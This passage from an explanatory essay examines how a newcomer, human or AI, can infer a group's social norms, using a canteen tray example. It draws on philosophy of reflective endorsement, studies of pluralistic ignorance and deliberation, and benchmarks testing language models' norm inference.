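She also suggests testing a commitment by asking whether people would keep it if they knew where it came from. If virtue were an invention of politicians to keep people in line, as Bernard Mandeville ironically claimed, we would see little reason to give anything up for it. Diners who learned that the tray rule began as a manager's scheme to dismiss a cleaner might drop it, or they might decide they liked clean tables anyway.

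Reflection needs somewhere to stop, since we can ask why any reason counts as a reason. For Korsgaard, it stops at a practical identity, a description under which a person values herself, such as being someone's friend or a member of a certain religion. Her argument shows that each of us must act on some such identity, but not which one. A diner who thinks of herself as a colleague of the people who clear the trays and another who thinks of herself as a paying customer can both reflect carefully and still disagree about what to do with their trays.

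In *Universality and the Reflective Self*, Nagel (1996) asks why the reflective self has to decide anything at all, when it could remain a passive observer. Similarly, some diners in the canteen have no view about trays and might never form one, and the newcomer shouldn't count their silence as support or rejection. The authority Korsgaard describes is also primarily a person's authority over herself. She argues separately that people can obligate one another, and without an argument of that kind, the considered judgement of nine diners wouldn't bind the other three.

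### What counts as ideal reflection

In *Dispositional theories of value*, Lewis (1999) proposes that our values are whatever we would tend to value under ideal conditions. He regards this as a schema, because it leaves open what valuing is, which conditions are ideal and who "we" are. He answers that valuing something means desiring to desire it, which is a second-order desire in Frankfurt's sense, and that conditions are ideal when we have the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with the thing.

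Picturing a situation vividly is more demanding than knowing the facts about it. A diner may know that 36 of every 100 trays are left on the tables without having pictured the job of clearing them. The newcomer could describe the job to her or, better, invite her to do it for a day. The result also depends on who belongs to the group whose dispositions count. If the cleaner does, the norm has one more supporter, and perhaps a much keener one.

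Yudkowsky (2004) proposed the most ambitious version of reflective endorsement in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, which is about what an extremely powerful AI should do on behalf of all humanity. In his simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Someone who hands him box A follows his decision but ignores his *volition*, meaning what he would choose if he knew where the diamond was.

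The proposal extends this to what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished to be, and "had grown up farther together". The last condition matters for norms. Yudkowsky doesn't want to extrapolate what each person would conclude alone, because people predictably influence one another.

He also names three ways in which an extrapolation can become untrustworthy.

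- *Spread* is unpredictability. A diner might come out for or against trays depending on whom she happened to talk to.
- *Muddle* is inconsistency. She would resent a rule about trays and also resent the mess without one.
- *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to her as she is now.

Yudkowsky argues that human helpers should not extrapolate a friend's wishes beyond the point where the friend would readily agree. If the friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, the helper should accept that. A newcomer to a canteen is in the helper's position, so they should not attribute to the regulars a norm that the regulars would accept only after a year of moral philosophy. The same limit would apply to an AI system unless its predictions were much more reliable than a person's.

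The extrapolated wishes must then cohere, which Yudkowsky distinguishes from winning a vote. A weak, muddled preference held by 60% of people might be countered by a strong, clear one held by 10%. He gives no formula for this, but if coherence were simply numbers multiplied by strength, the 10% would have to care more than six times as much. A learner would also struggle to measure strength of feeling, because people can complain loudly about things they barely care about. A newcomer could easily adopt his proposal to require less agreement for refraining from something than for actively bringing it about.

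### Private opinion and public conduct

The approach is useful because people's conduct, and their beliefs about one another, often don't reveal what they privately think. Two lines of research show how large the gap can be.

Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller studied attitudes to alcohol among Princeton undergraduates in the early 1990s. Students rated how comfortable they felt with drinking on campus and how comfortable they thought the average student felt. On an 11-point scale, they put themselves at about 5.3 and the average student at about 7.0. In a large enough sample, these figures should nearly match if students judge their peers accurately. Psychologists call this error pluralistic ignorance. Students hid their own unease but believed the cheerfulness they saw in others who were drinking was real.

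The same gap appeared when students compared themselves with their friends. Over a semester, the men's attitudes moved towards what they wrongly believed to be the norm, while the women's did not. If people adjust their opinions to fit a mistaken belief about the group, the belief gradually becomes true, so the answer a learner gets depends on when it asks.

Correcting the mistake can also change behaviour. Schroeder and Prentice (1998) assigned 143 first-year students either to a discussion of how they misjudged one another's views on drinking or to one about making individual decisions when drinking. Four to six months later, the first group reported drinking less than the second. The effect seemed to come from weaker pressure to drink, with less sign that students had changed their minds about alcohol. However, the drinking was self-reported, and students who had learned that many classmates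 were secretly uneasy about drinking might have felt freer to admit to drinking little.

In a study published in 2020, the economists Leonardo Bursztyn, Alessandra González and David Yanagizawa-Drott found firmer evidence in Saudi Arabia. They recruited 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh and held sessions of about 30 men from the same area. Each man said privately whether women should be allowed to work outside the home, then guessed how many of the others in the room agreed. About 87% agreed, but the average guess was 63%. The researchers told a random half of the men the true figure for their session. All the men then chose between a small gift card and signing their wives up with a job-matching service.

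| | Not told | Told the true figure |
|---|---|---|
| Signed up for the job service | 23% | 32% |
| Wife had applied for a job outside the home, months later | 6% | 16% |
| Wife had been to an interview for one | 1% | 6% |

The wives' actual employment rose by only a couple of percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance. Even so, telling a man what his neighbours thought changed what he did, which would be hard to explain if he had already been acting on his own opinion.

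The 87% is unlikely to come from men trying to please their peers, because they believed their peers were more conservative than they were, but they may have wanted to please the researchers. A man can also agree that women "should be allowed to work" without wanting his own wife to take a job, so the 68% of informed men who didn't sign up weren't necessarily insincere.

In both cases, inferring the group's views from what members did, or from what they said about each other, would have given the wrong answer. The Oregon landlords' guesses about one another were wrong in the same way.

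### Recovering endorsement from behaviour

If members' conduct departs from their considered judgement in a known way, a learner can try to infer that judgement from their conduct. Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman published a method for doing this in 2016. They used Bayesian inference, as in inverse reinforcement learning, but their model of the demonstrator included false beliefs and a bias towards immediate rewards.

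In one example, a person sets off for a vegetarian café. The shortest route passes a doughnut shop, and he goes in. Another branch of the same shop was closer to where he started, so someone who had wanted doughnuts all along would have gone there. A learner that assumes good planning has trouble explaining this path, but one that allows for temptation can infer that he preferred the café and gave in. If he takes a longer route that avoids the doughnut shop, it can infer that he expected to be tempted. People who saw the same kinds of path also explained them by temptation or mistaken beliefs, so the model resembles how people ordinarily interpret each other's behaviour.

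The bias they modelled is hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward R that arrives after a delay D has a present value of R / (1 + kD). Suppose that walking to the rack to return her tray costs a diner 2 immediately and gives her a satisfaction worth 3 ten minutes later. Let k be 0.1 per minute. At the table, the satisfaction is worth 3 / (1 + 1) = 1.5, less than the cost, so she leaves her tray. Four hours earlier, the cost is discounted to 2 / 25 = 0.08 and the satisfaction to 3 / 26 = 0.115, so she plans every morning to return the tray but never does.

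A learner that correctly models her bias concludes that she endorses returning the tray. A learner that assumed no bias would conclude from her behavior at lunch that she cares less about a clear conscience than about avoiding the walk. Her behavior at lunch alone can't show which conclusion is right, for the reason Armstrong and Mindermann gave. Her morning statements would help, and so would any steps she takes to bind herself, such as sitting beside the rack or asking a colleague to remind her.

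Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan made a related argument about online platforms in 2022. In their model, a user's impulsive side may keep scrolling after their reflective side would have stopped. Long sessions can therefore mean that the content is worthwhile or that it is hard to put down, and a platform that maximises time spent may make its users worse off. The argument is theoretical, but it points to better evidence in the choices people make in a cooler state, such as whether to open an app at all or delete it. For norms, the comparable evidence is what members arrange in advance, such as the rules they write for a new canteen or what they tell their children.

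Even with a perfect model of the diners' biases, we could infer only what each diner wants for herself. A diner who plans every morning to return her tray may see this as a private resolution, like a plan to go running, rather than a norm for everyone.

### Asking which values are wiser

In 2024, Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman published a method for asking people directly while letting them learn from one another. It builds what they call a *moral graph*.

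1. A participant discusses a difficult question with a chatbot, which asks what she would pay attention to in making a good choice. The chatbot summarises her answer as a value.
2. Participants then read stories about someone who used to act on one value and has come to act on another, and say whether that person became wiser.
3. Each judgement that someone did adds weight to an arrow from the old value to the new one. The values that collect the most support in this way come out on top.

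The result can differ sharply from that of a vote. Suppose six diners care most about tidy tables, four about a restful lunch and two about making things easier for the cleaner. Tidiness would win a vote. But if most diners in each of the first two groups think that someone who moved from caring about tables to caring about the cleaner had become wiser, the cleaner's convenience wins, even though only two diners originally put it first.

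They tried the method with a representative sample of 500 Americans on three divisive questions, including one about advising a girl considering an abortion. Values from people with relevant experience, such as women who had sought advice about abortion themselves, often ranked highest, although nobody had designated them experts. Some 89% of participants felt well represented, and a similar share thought the final graph was fair, even if their own value wasn't ranked wisest.

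Those figures measure satisfaction with the process, not how well it predicts what people would endorse after long reflection. A language model also helped word the values and the stories, and a well-told story can make almost any change of mind look like growth. The method does record *why* the diners would favour returning trays, which the newcomer needs to know to handle a case nobody has discussed, such as a day when the cleaner is off sick.

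### Deliberation before the count

A learner can also ask people for their views after letting them reflect. One way is a deliberative poll, a format the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the late 1980s. Organisers survey a random sample of people, give them balanced briefing material, and have them discuss it in small moderated groups and question experts. Then they repeat the survey.

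In September 2019, 523 American voters spent a long weekend in Texas deliberating about policy proposals at an event called America in One Room, and 844 others answered the same questions without deliberating. On most of the proposals that had divided the parties most sharply, Republicans and Democrats who took part moved closer together. The comparison group makes it unlikely that outside events caused the shift, but it can't show which part of the weekend did. Spending four days in good company with strangers may soften views that reading the same facts at home would not.

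In 2024, Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues published tests of a cheaper format in which an AI system acts as mediator. Members of a small British group each write an opinion on a political question. The system drafts statements that it predicts the group will support, the members rank and criticise them, and the system revises. In experiments with more than 5,000 participants, members preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and groups tended to be less divided afterwards.

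The 56% preference for the system is modest, though the comparison was with people trying to do the same job. A more serious limit here is that the mediator doesn't check facts or press anyone for reasons. A group could agree warmly on a statement that rests on a false belief about how trays get washed, and the mediator would leave that belief uncorrected, as it would Fred's mistake about box A in Yudkowsky's example.

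Participants in these trials considered what policies to adopt or how an AI should give advice, and none of the trials was designed to identify a norm. To test whether deliberation can identify one, researchers would need to study a group whose norm they already knew and check whether deliberation recovered that norm or replaced it.

### When reflection depends on its starting point

Rawls raised the possibility that the judgements we start from, or the course of our reflection, affect the conclusions we reach. This can happen without any irrationality. Suppose there are two reasons for a tray norm and three against, all equally good, and a diner stops thinking once one side is two reasons ahead. She will endorse the norm if she hears the two reasons in favour first, and reject it if she first hears two of the reasons against. Korsgaard describes the end of reflection as a kind of satisfaction,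 which a person can reach before considering all the reasons.

Whoever arranges the reflection influences the result. A briefing that opens with the cleaner's sore back and one that opens with the company's savings on staff may both be accurate but lead diners to different answers. The briefing may even affect whether a diner answers as a colleague or as a customer.

The newcomer can measure some of the effect of framing by giving different diners different briefings. If five of six support the norm after one briefing and two of six after the other, framing is an obvious possible explanation. But a gap at least that large in the same direction would arise by chance about 12% of the time, so a group of 12 is too small to settle the matter. In a large group, the learner could accept only the norms that people support under every reasonable framing and report the rest as undetermined.

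*The Method of Reflective Equilibrium* defends the approach against two versions of this worry. The first is that considered judgements are merely prejudices. The paper replies that comparing them with background theories and other people's beliefs removes enough of the bias. The second is that the method leaves the choice of principles open, and the paper replies that such matters can't be settled independently of anyone's judgement. This second reply is good if the question is what is right, but it helps less with identifying a group's norms, because the answer can be checked against what members currently expect of one another.

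### Flattering answers

People also say they endorse a norm because it sounds good. Suppose that diners who endorse the tray norm say so 95% of the time, and that those who don't still say they do half the time, because the other answer seems selfish. If e is the share who really endorse it, the share who say yes is 0.95e + 0.5(1 − e). Nine yeses out of 12 imply that e is about 56%, or between six and seven diners. Under these assumptions, a yes is weak evidence because it multiplies the odds of real endorsement by only 1.9, while a no divides them by ten.

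One remedy is to make each answer deniable. Each diner secretly tosses a coin, says yes if it lands heads, and answers truthfully if it lands tails. Nobody can tell whether a particular yes came from the coin, but the learner can still estimate the overall share of diners whose truthful answer is yes. The coin tosses add noise to that estimate. If the true share is 75%, the estimate would typically be off by about 19 percentage points with 12 diners and about two with 1,200.

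Asking people to back their answer with money or effort works better in small groups. The Saudi men gave up a gift card to sign up for the job service. The newcomer could ask for volunteers to move the rack nearer the door and see which of the nine turn up.

### Members who never agree

On dispositional accounts such as Lewis's, a value is whatever we are disposed to respond to in a certain way. It is then unclear what to say when some of us are disposed to respond differently, a recurring problem that Egan (2012) discusses as "nonconvergence" in *Relativist Dispositional Theories of Value*. For Rawls, how people's conceptions of justice differed would itself be "a matter of first importance".

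Disagreement that persists after reflection is less of a problem for a learner of norms than for a philosopher who wants one account of value. If the frequent and occasional diners still disagree after hearing the same facts and each other's reasons, the learner should report that the canteen has two standards, or a standard for some diners and none for the rest. Such disagreement is better evidence of separate norms than any pattern in what diners do with their trays, because ignorance and carelessness no longer explain the difference. Yudkowsky recommends similar caution where the stakes are much higher. When an extrapolation becomes too chaotic, his AI must not guess, and should leave the problem pending, call a programmer or shut down safely.

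The drawback is that reflection may not give an answer exactly when the newcomer needs one, such as when they are holding a tray and have to put it somewhere.

### Each member's endorsement and the group's

"The members endorse the norm" can mean that each member would support it, or that they support it together and know that they do. The Saudi men individually supported women's right to work, but most underestimated how many other men agreed.

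Suppose nine of the 12 diners in a canteen would uphold a tray norm, by complying and by reminding others, if at least seven other people supported it. Each guesses that only five do, so nobody upholds the norm, and a learner watching the canteen sees no sign of one. Then the 12 discuss it. Each of the nine learns that the other eight support the norm, and all nine start to uphold it. No member's own endorsement has changed, but the group now has a standard it can act on.

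This is why the joint discussion in the canteen is ambiguous evidence. It may have revealed an existing norm, or it may have created one by letting people see each other's hands go up. To tell which, a learner should ask members privately beforehand what they think and what they believe the others think. If most members support the norm and believe that the others do too, the group probably has the norm already. If most support it but wrongly believe that the others don't, they agree but don't yet have a norm, and an announcement might be enough to create one.

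Conditional endorsement also makes it risky to interview members separately and add up their answers. A diner who says "yes, if the others do" can't be counted as a yes or a no. And when the questions are linked, as with the guests' trays, a group can endorse each premise by majority and still reject the conclusion that follows, even after everyone has reflected.

### A better norm than the one in force

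Reflection can also lead members to endorse a norm the group does not yet have. Suppose the 12 diners consider the matter carefully and all conclude that people should stack their trays at the end of each table, which spares everyone the walk and saves the cleaner time. They may be right, but nobody currently expects stacking or has ever rebuked a diner for failing to stack. A newcomer who starts stacking tomorrow will puzzle the others, because she has designed a new norm instead of identifying an existing one.

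The drinking studies show the reverse error. Many students would have rejected the pressure to drink on reflection, but the pressure was real. Under Bicchieri's definition, the norm could exist as long as enough students preferred to conform given what they believed others did and expected. Someone who concluded from students' private opinions that the campus had no such norm would have wrongly predicted how they behaved at parties.

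A defender of reflective endorsement can reply that the approach is meant to tell an agent which norm to *follow*, not to predict who will get disapproving looks, and that an agent has a reason not to follow a rule that survives only because people misread one another. This is a fair reply to someone deciding what to do, but it doesn't answer the question of which norms are in force.

The gap narrows if the learner limits what members reflect on. She can present only candidate norms backed by independent evidence, such as rebukes, apologies or stated expectations, and ask which ones members would keep after learning the facts. She can also prefer small revisions to large ones, as in Rawls's first reading of reflective equilibrium. In the canteen, returning trays passes both tests, since nine abandoned trays drew rebukes and nine regulars speak up for the practice. Stacking passes neither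 test until somebody proposes it and the others agree.

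## How well trained agents and language models infer norms

Most of the methods so far rely on a researcher to write a likelihood, list the candidate norms or organise a discussion. A neural network can instead learn from experience what a group tolerates, and a language model can try to infer it from what it observes. Several studies have tested how well they do this without being told the norm.

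### Learning from public sanctions

In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) built agents that learn by trial and error. The agents move around a simulated world and can zap one another with a beam that punishes the target. Whenever an agent has another in range, it can fire, which counts as disapproval, or hold fire, which counts as approval. Each time, every agent receives a record of who could have zapped whom, what the potential punisher saw, and whether it fired.

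Each agent trains a classifier on these records to predict, from what a potential punisher sees, whether the group would approve. A single view is enough because agents in these simulations change colour according to what they have recently done. Vinitsky and colleagues compare this to meeting a child with chocolate all over her face and inferring that she stole the cookie without having seen her do it.

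Each agent has an added incentive to punish conduct that its classifier labels as disapproved, so its punishments come to match the group's. These punishments reduce what agents gain from disapproved conduct. In two simulated problems where everyone gains from cooperation but each agent has an incentive to free-ride, groups of these agents developed norms against free-riding and earned more. The norms grew out of patterns that arose by chance early in training, so the study mainly shows how a population can create a norm.

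Diners in the canteen left 36 trays behind, and someone objected to nine. A classifier that treated silence as approval and reported the more common response would wrongly label leaving a tray as approved. Counting each bystander's response would make this worse. If four people were in earshot of each abandoned tray, they objected at only 6% of 144 opportunities. As with the rebuked coffee drinkers, the learner needs to compare how often each action draws an objection.

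These agents also know in advance which events are sanctions, whereas human drivers have to work out from context whether a honk is a reproach or a warning.

### Fifty arbitrary norms in a grid world

*NormGym* tests whether a newcomer can identify an existing norm. Its 50 norms, grouped into four families, are arbitrary so that a language model can't rely on customs it learned in training.

| Family | Norms | Example |
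|---|---|---|
| Access | 12 | Leave only by the left door |
| Procedure | 11 | Move only on even-numbered turns |
| Coordination | 16 | Queue in a zigzag |
| Allocation | 11 | Fill the seats column by column, starting on the left |

The newcomer first spends 200 steps in a simulated café with five to nine other agents. It has its own task, such as ordering at the counter and then leaving by a particular door. At every step it records its best guess at the norm and its confidence in that guess. One of the others ignores the norm and takes the shortest route to its goal, while the rest comply. A red cross immediately marks each violation, whoever commits it.

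The newcomer then keeps its last guess and carries out new tasks, three in the café and three in another setting, such as a bank or a library. The researchers designed each task so that the shortest route breaks the norm. An episode counts as a success only if the newcomer reaches both of its goals without breaking the norm.

| Newcomer | Success in the café | Success elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | 51.3% |
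| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% | 16.7% |
| Best of four smaller language models | 3.3% | 4.0% |
| Reinforcement learning (better of two networks) | 12.7% | 2.0% |
| People (best result for each norm) | 88.0% | 88.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 90.7% | 88.7% |

Claude Opus 5 reached 95.7% of its goals in the café, so the tasks weren't hard for it. Telling GPT-5.6 Sol the norm eliminated about five-sixths of its failures there, which suggests that most came from not knowing it. The results were similar in unfamiliar settings, so what the stronger models had learned mostly applied there too.

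The averages don't show that the models have different weaknesses. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 69% of café tests on access norms but only 21% of those on queues. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 67% of the tests on queues but only 30% of those on norms about sharing seats, doors and space.

The human figure uses only the best result on each norm, so it overstates how well a typical participant did. Fifty people each tried two norms from a set of 25, so about four people tried each norm. If each of four people had a 41% chance of solving a norm, at least one of them would solve it about 88% of the time. The average participant may therefore have done no better than Claude Opus 5. The researchers intended the figure only to show that people can solve the tasks.

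The reinforcement learning agents had far more practice, since each norm had its own network, which trained for a million steps. Without penalties for violations and collisions, the networks reached nearly all their goals in the café but usually broke the norm. With penalties, they waited on about 55% of steps, and in a fifth of the tests they only waited. They seem to have learned that moving was risky without learning which moves broke the norm.

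### Learning from one's own violations and from others

To measure how beliefs changed, the researchers had GPT-5.6 Sol grade 70,000 of the newcomers' stated guesses, including its own, on a scale from 1 to 7. Human raters agreed with its grade in about 70% of a sample of 300 and disagreed in 14%. The guesses improved most after a newcomer's own violations, less after it saw someone else's, and hardly at all after it saw others comply. Human participants, by contrast, said they had relied mainly on watching others, or on both that and their own experience.

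In one episode, GPT-5.6 Sol inferred that agents were forbidden to move within a distance of six from an agent of another social group. Every violation gets a red cross, but other agents made 173 such moves over 56 steps without getting one. Any one of those moves was enough to refute the rule. Even if only 5% of violations got a cross, the chance of seeing none in 173 violations would be about 1 in 7,000. The model revised the rule only after getting a cross itself.

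The design of the models' memory may explain part of this difference. At each step, a model receives a written record of its last ten steps, including any crosses it received, and up to five of its older violations. Crosses on other agents appear only in the picture of the current step, so a model keeps no record of one unless it mentions it in its reasoning. Adding those crosses to the written record would show whether the models can't learn from other agents' sanctions or just lack a record of them. Missing records are a weaker explanation for the failure to learn from compliance, because the memory lists the other agents' positions over the last ten steps.

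Even good guesses included unnecessary rules. Of the rules in Claude Opus 5's final beliefs, 43% were spurious and another 29% repeated the task instructions. For one queueing norm, it described the queue correctly but added a compulsory exit route and several areas to avoid. The Bayesian learners in Oldenburg and Tan's orchard also accepted spurious norms along with real ones. A spurious prohibition only does harm if it blocks the newcomer's way, which may explain how Claude Opus 5 had the highest success rate despite so many spurious rules.

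The researchers also tried fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of a particular task. They trained a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, on 33 of the norms, one family at a time, and kept the other 17 for testing. The table shows how accurately the model performed each training task on the unseen norms, and how often it then succeeded in the full café test. Without fine-tuning, it never succeeded in that test.

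| Training task | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Success in the café |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the norm from a list | 16.6% | 47.0% | 3.9% |
| Choose a compliant action | 26.0% | 55.7% | 2.0% |
| Judge whether another agent's move breaks the norm | 53.4% | 79.9% | 0.0% |
| Choose actions and judge moves | 39.7% | 70.2% | 13.7% |

After training, the model could judge other agents' moves fairly well when asked, but it still barely revised its beliefs after seeing what other agents did. The ability to judge moves evidently isn't enough if the model doesn't use it during its own task.

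With three tests for each of 17 norms, 13.7% is seven successes out of 51, and 3.9% is two. The combined training looks promising, but these counts are too small to rank the other tasks. Larger models might benefit more from the same training.

### A hidden norm for joining a debate

In *Reading the Room*, the newcomer has to discover a hidden norm for writing messages. It debates difficult multiple-choice questions with two other language models, which share their reasoning only if its messages follow the norm. Otherwise, it gets the reply "No response." *Reading the Room* uses 48 norms, such as including a smiley, staying under 30 words, or replacing "and" with the made-up word "drendal". The newcomer observes most rounds at first and takes part more often over the course of 50 questions.

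The simplest newcomer had only a memory of its last ten debates. It rarely followed the norms, even with a version of Claude Sonnet, and it answered fewer than 30% of the questions correctly. The researchers then added a separate module that rewrites the newcomer's messages before it sends them, and compared four designs.

- Direct Edit shows a language model some past conversations and asks it to make the message consistent with them. It never states a norm.
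- Infer + Edit first describes the norm in one or two sentences, then edits the message to fit.
- Contrastive compares conversations among members with the newcomer's own attempts, including those that met a refusal, and looks for what the newcomer left out.
- Theory of Mind keeps a record of what each member seems to believe about the norm and how strongly that member enforces it, then combines these into a guess.

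Direct Edit did best, and its messages followed the norm about 61% of the time on average. Infer + Edit's results depended heavily on its language model, averaging 6% with Qwen3 8B, 12% with GPT-5 Nano and 63% with Gemma 4 31B. Contrastive learned some norms very well but never followed many others.

In a smaller comparison on six norms, with every method using Qwen3 8B, Theory of Mind reached 20% and Infer + Edit reached 2%. Adding guesses about what the members thought of the newcomer raised Theory of Mind's result only to 21%. With so few norms, the averages are very uncertain, and one or two easy norms could account for most of the gap between Theory of Mind and Infer + Edit.

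*Reading the Room* concludes that a newcomer needs a module dedicated to norms, not just memory. But the newcomers it compared also had different prompts. The memory-only newcomer's prompt didn't mention a norm and only instructed it to find constructive ways to restart the discussion if others were unwilling to engage. The Contrastive and Theory of Mind prompts stated that a hidden norm existed and suggested looking for required words, symbols or formatting. Direct Edit's prompt instructed the model to match the members' style, which is the right strategy here. Giving the memory-only newcomer the same hints would show how much of the improvement came from the modules' structure.

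The scores also depend on both whether a model identifies a norm and whether it can follow it. Messages followed norms about adding a symbol or fixed phrase 61% of the time, but norms about using a word an exact number of times only 17% of the time. A model might know it must use "true" exactly twice and still miscount. The known-norm condition in *NormGym* helps separate these problems.

Other differences are harder to explain. Using Direct Edit, Qwen3 8B began its messages with the made-up word "gramblix" 62% of the time when the norm required it, but with "zorbax" less than 2% of the time under an equivalent norm. (The results for single norms are approximate, since the paper gives the norm of including a check mark as 79% in one place and 55% in another.)

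### Habits that nobody enforces

In another test, individual members also had habits that no one enforced. In one debate, the norm was to include a lightning bolt, but members also used a star, the word "side" and the made-up word "velmish". Leaving out the last three had no consequences, so the newcomer should have adopted only the lightning bolt.

The modules mostly copied the habits too. The better a module and its model followed the norm, the more often they copied at least one habit, and many combinations of module and model copied habits more often than they followed the norm. Contrastive and Theory of Mind, which take refusals into account, copied somewhat less. In the lightning-bolt debate, Theory of Mind described all four features as compulsory and made up purposes for some of them, such as using stars for secondary points. In another debate, the norm was a star, but Contrastive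 identified it as "velmish".

The rate for habits can be higher than the rate for the norm even if the models didn't favor the habits. A module that copied each feature it saw half the time, independently of the others, would follow the norm in 50% of messages and copy at least one of three habits in 87.5%, even though it didn't distinguish the norm from the habits at all.

Two kinds of evidence could have distinguished habits from norms. If one member leaves out another's habit and still gets answers, the habit isn't compulsory. The newcomer could also drop one feature at a time and see whether the others stop replying. A newcomer that copies everything gets answers but never learns what it could have left out. Copying everything is still a sensible policy if it has no downside.

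To give copying a downside, the researchers limited the newcomer's messages to 200 words and gave members long-winded habits, such as opening with a sonnet or laying out the reasoning in 12 numbered steps. They told the newcomer and its module about the limit. Accuracy and norm-following both dropped steeply for nearly every combination, and by more than half for Gemma 4 31B, the strongest model.

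*Reading the Room* takes this as evidence that the models kept copying and ran out of space for the norm and the answer. The drop was largest where copying had been most common, which supports this reading. But the evidence is indirect, because long-winded messages may also have made the norm harder to spot. The paper contrasts the models with children, who copy pointless actions less when copying has a downside, according to an experiment by Keupp and colleagues.

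*NormGym* includes a similar test with a better result. The researchers took eight norms that GPT-5.6 Sol had followed perfectly and gave all the other agents a shared habit, such as waiting after every move. The model still succeeded every time on six norms. It did worse on the two that banned using a particular door, and in one of these it took the pauses as evidence of rules about queueing and right of way. Because the researchers chose only norms the model had already mastered, the result doesn't show how habits would affect a newcomer still unsure of the norms.

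### Sanctions in a group chat

The sanctions in *SCENE* are often indirect and easier to miss than refusals or red crosses. The scenarios include six kinds: disapproving emojis, ignoring the message, a pointed hint, direct criticism, a change of subject and mocking imitation. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, plays the three or four other members of each chat. The tested model isn't told that there is a norm or that anyone is evaluating it.

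The 14 norms form seven opposing pairs. For example, members of one group respond to bad news with dark jokes, while members of another respond with sympathy. The pairing matters because a model that always shows sympathy would do perfectly in the second group without inferring anything.

The researchers combined these norms with 13 situations, such as the release of exam results, and with different ways of prompting the model to act. They sampled 200 combinations and ran each five times, for 1,000 chats per model. (The paper reports 21,952 valid combinations, although its categories allow at most 15,288. The results don't depend on this number.)

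The first measure was how often a model backed down within three turns of a sanction, for instance by apologising or changing its style. The second was a rank correlation between how often members had demonstrated the norm before the model's first breach and the share of the model's later actions that breached it. A negative correlation means that more demonstrations tended to go with a lower rate of later breaches.

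| Model | Backed down after a sanction | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.3% | −0.334 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.7% | −0.243 |
| Gemma 3-27B | 71.9% | −0.045 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.7% | −0.035 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 62.3% | −0.020 |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 57.6% | 0.007 |

Models backed down after 80.4% of direct criticisms but only 61.4% of mocking imitations, which suggests that they sometimes failed to detect the irony. The correlation differed clearly from zero only for the first two models.

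However, a negative correlation could arise without any learning. Suppose some norms suit a model's usual style. In chats with those norms, its first breach tends to come late, after many demonstrations, and it seldom breaches again. In chats where the norm goes against its style, it breaches early and often. More demonstrations before the first breach would then go with fewer later breaches, even if the model ignored the demonstrations. Varying the number of demonstrations at random would avoid this problem.

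The opposing pairs show that models have strong defaults. Compliance averaged 99% when the norm was informal address and 64% when it was formal address. It averaged 91% for detailed answers and 82% for concise ones. The 64% may mean that models often adapted to a formal group, but it may also include messages in which they had no reason to address anyone.

The figures for backing down depend on how Gemini 3 Flash, which also served as the judge, labelled each message. In one published chat, the norm is to answer factual questions in a single word or line. Claude Opus 4.7 gives a 15-word answer, which the judge labels a breach. Another member then says she will run some tests, which the judge labels a sanction because it ignores the answer. Claude's next message counts as backing down, although it is about 20 words long. A reader might see only colleagues fixing a software bug in this exchange.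 The researchers also acknowledge that the judge could favour Gemini 3.1 Pro, a model from the same family.

The design should have allowed a test of whether models learn from other people's violations. In some scenarios, another member was supposed to break the norm and receive a sanction before the tested model first acted. But an audit found that members broke the norm in only 2.1% of chats, so either the audit didn't count the planned violations or most of them never happened. The published chat about the software bug was supposed to include a planned violation, but only a single harmless message comes before the model's first contribution.

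### How inconsistent the test groups are

Compared with the canteen, all three groups are remarkably orderly.

| Test | Members who break the norm | Sanctions | Misleading habits |
|---|---|---|---|
| *NormGym* | One agent ignores it during the learning phase | Mark every violation immediately | In one small test |
| *Reading the Room* | None | Follow every violation by the newcomer | In two tests |
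| *SCENE* | In 2.1% of chats | Present in over 99% of chats where the model breached, but often indirect | Not tested separately |

None of these tests shows how well a model would infer the norms of a group like the canteen's, where violations are common and most bring no rebuke. In *NormGym*, a learner could simply discard every candidate norm that forbids something an agent did without getting a cross. In *Reading the Room*, it could discard any feature that was missing from even one member's message. In the canteen, a learner using the same strategy would discard the tray norm as soon as someone left a tray and nobody objected.

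The tests also leave out sanctions that are mistaken, malicious or based on one person's private standards, like those of the irritable regular. The members never disagree about the norm, and the norm never changes. Some norms in *NormGym* set different rules for different groups, but everyone enforces the same rules. *NormGym* mentions noisy feedback, varied behaviour and conflicting or changing norms as features of real groups that its test simplifies.

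They could adapt their café to study several of these problems by letting half the agents ignore the norm, marking only a quarter of violations, or giving two groups incompatible norms. Unreliable sanctions might be especially hard for the current models, which learn mainly from their own violations. If only a quarter of those were marked with a cross, the models would lose most of their best evidence, and they might infer from the rest that they had broken no norm.

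## Choosing what to do when the approaches disagree

Applied to the same canteen, the approaches give conflicting verdicts.

| Approach | Verdict | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency rule | Return the tray (64 of 100 meals) | What will probably happen at the next meal? |
| Majority rule, on conduct | Leave the tray (8 of 12 diners) | What does a typical member do? |
| Bayesian inference | Depends on the assumed compliance rate and on who gave the rebukes | Is there a norm that people might enforce? |
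| Majority of considered opinion | Return the tray (9 of 12 diners) | What would members approve of? |

Much of the conflict disappears once the newcomer knows what she will use the answer for. To predict whether the next tray will come back, she should use the counts, and she can improve on 64% by noticing who is eating. If she only wants to avoid being told off, she can look at the rebukes, which followed a quarter of the abandoned trays. An irritable regular's rebuke counts here even if it reflects no norm, because it is as unpleasant as anyone else's. If she wants to act in a way the members would approve of, she should start from what nine of them said, allowing for answers meant to flatter and for the influence of the discussion.

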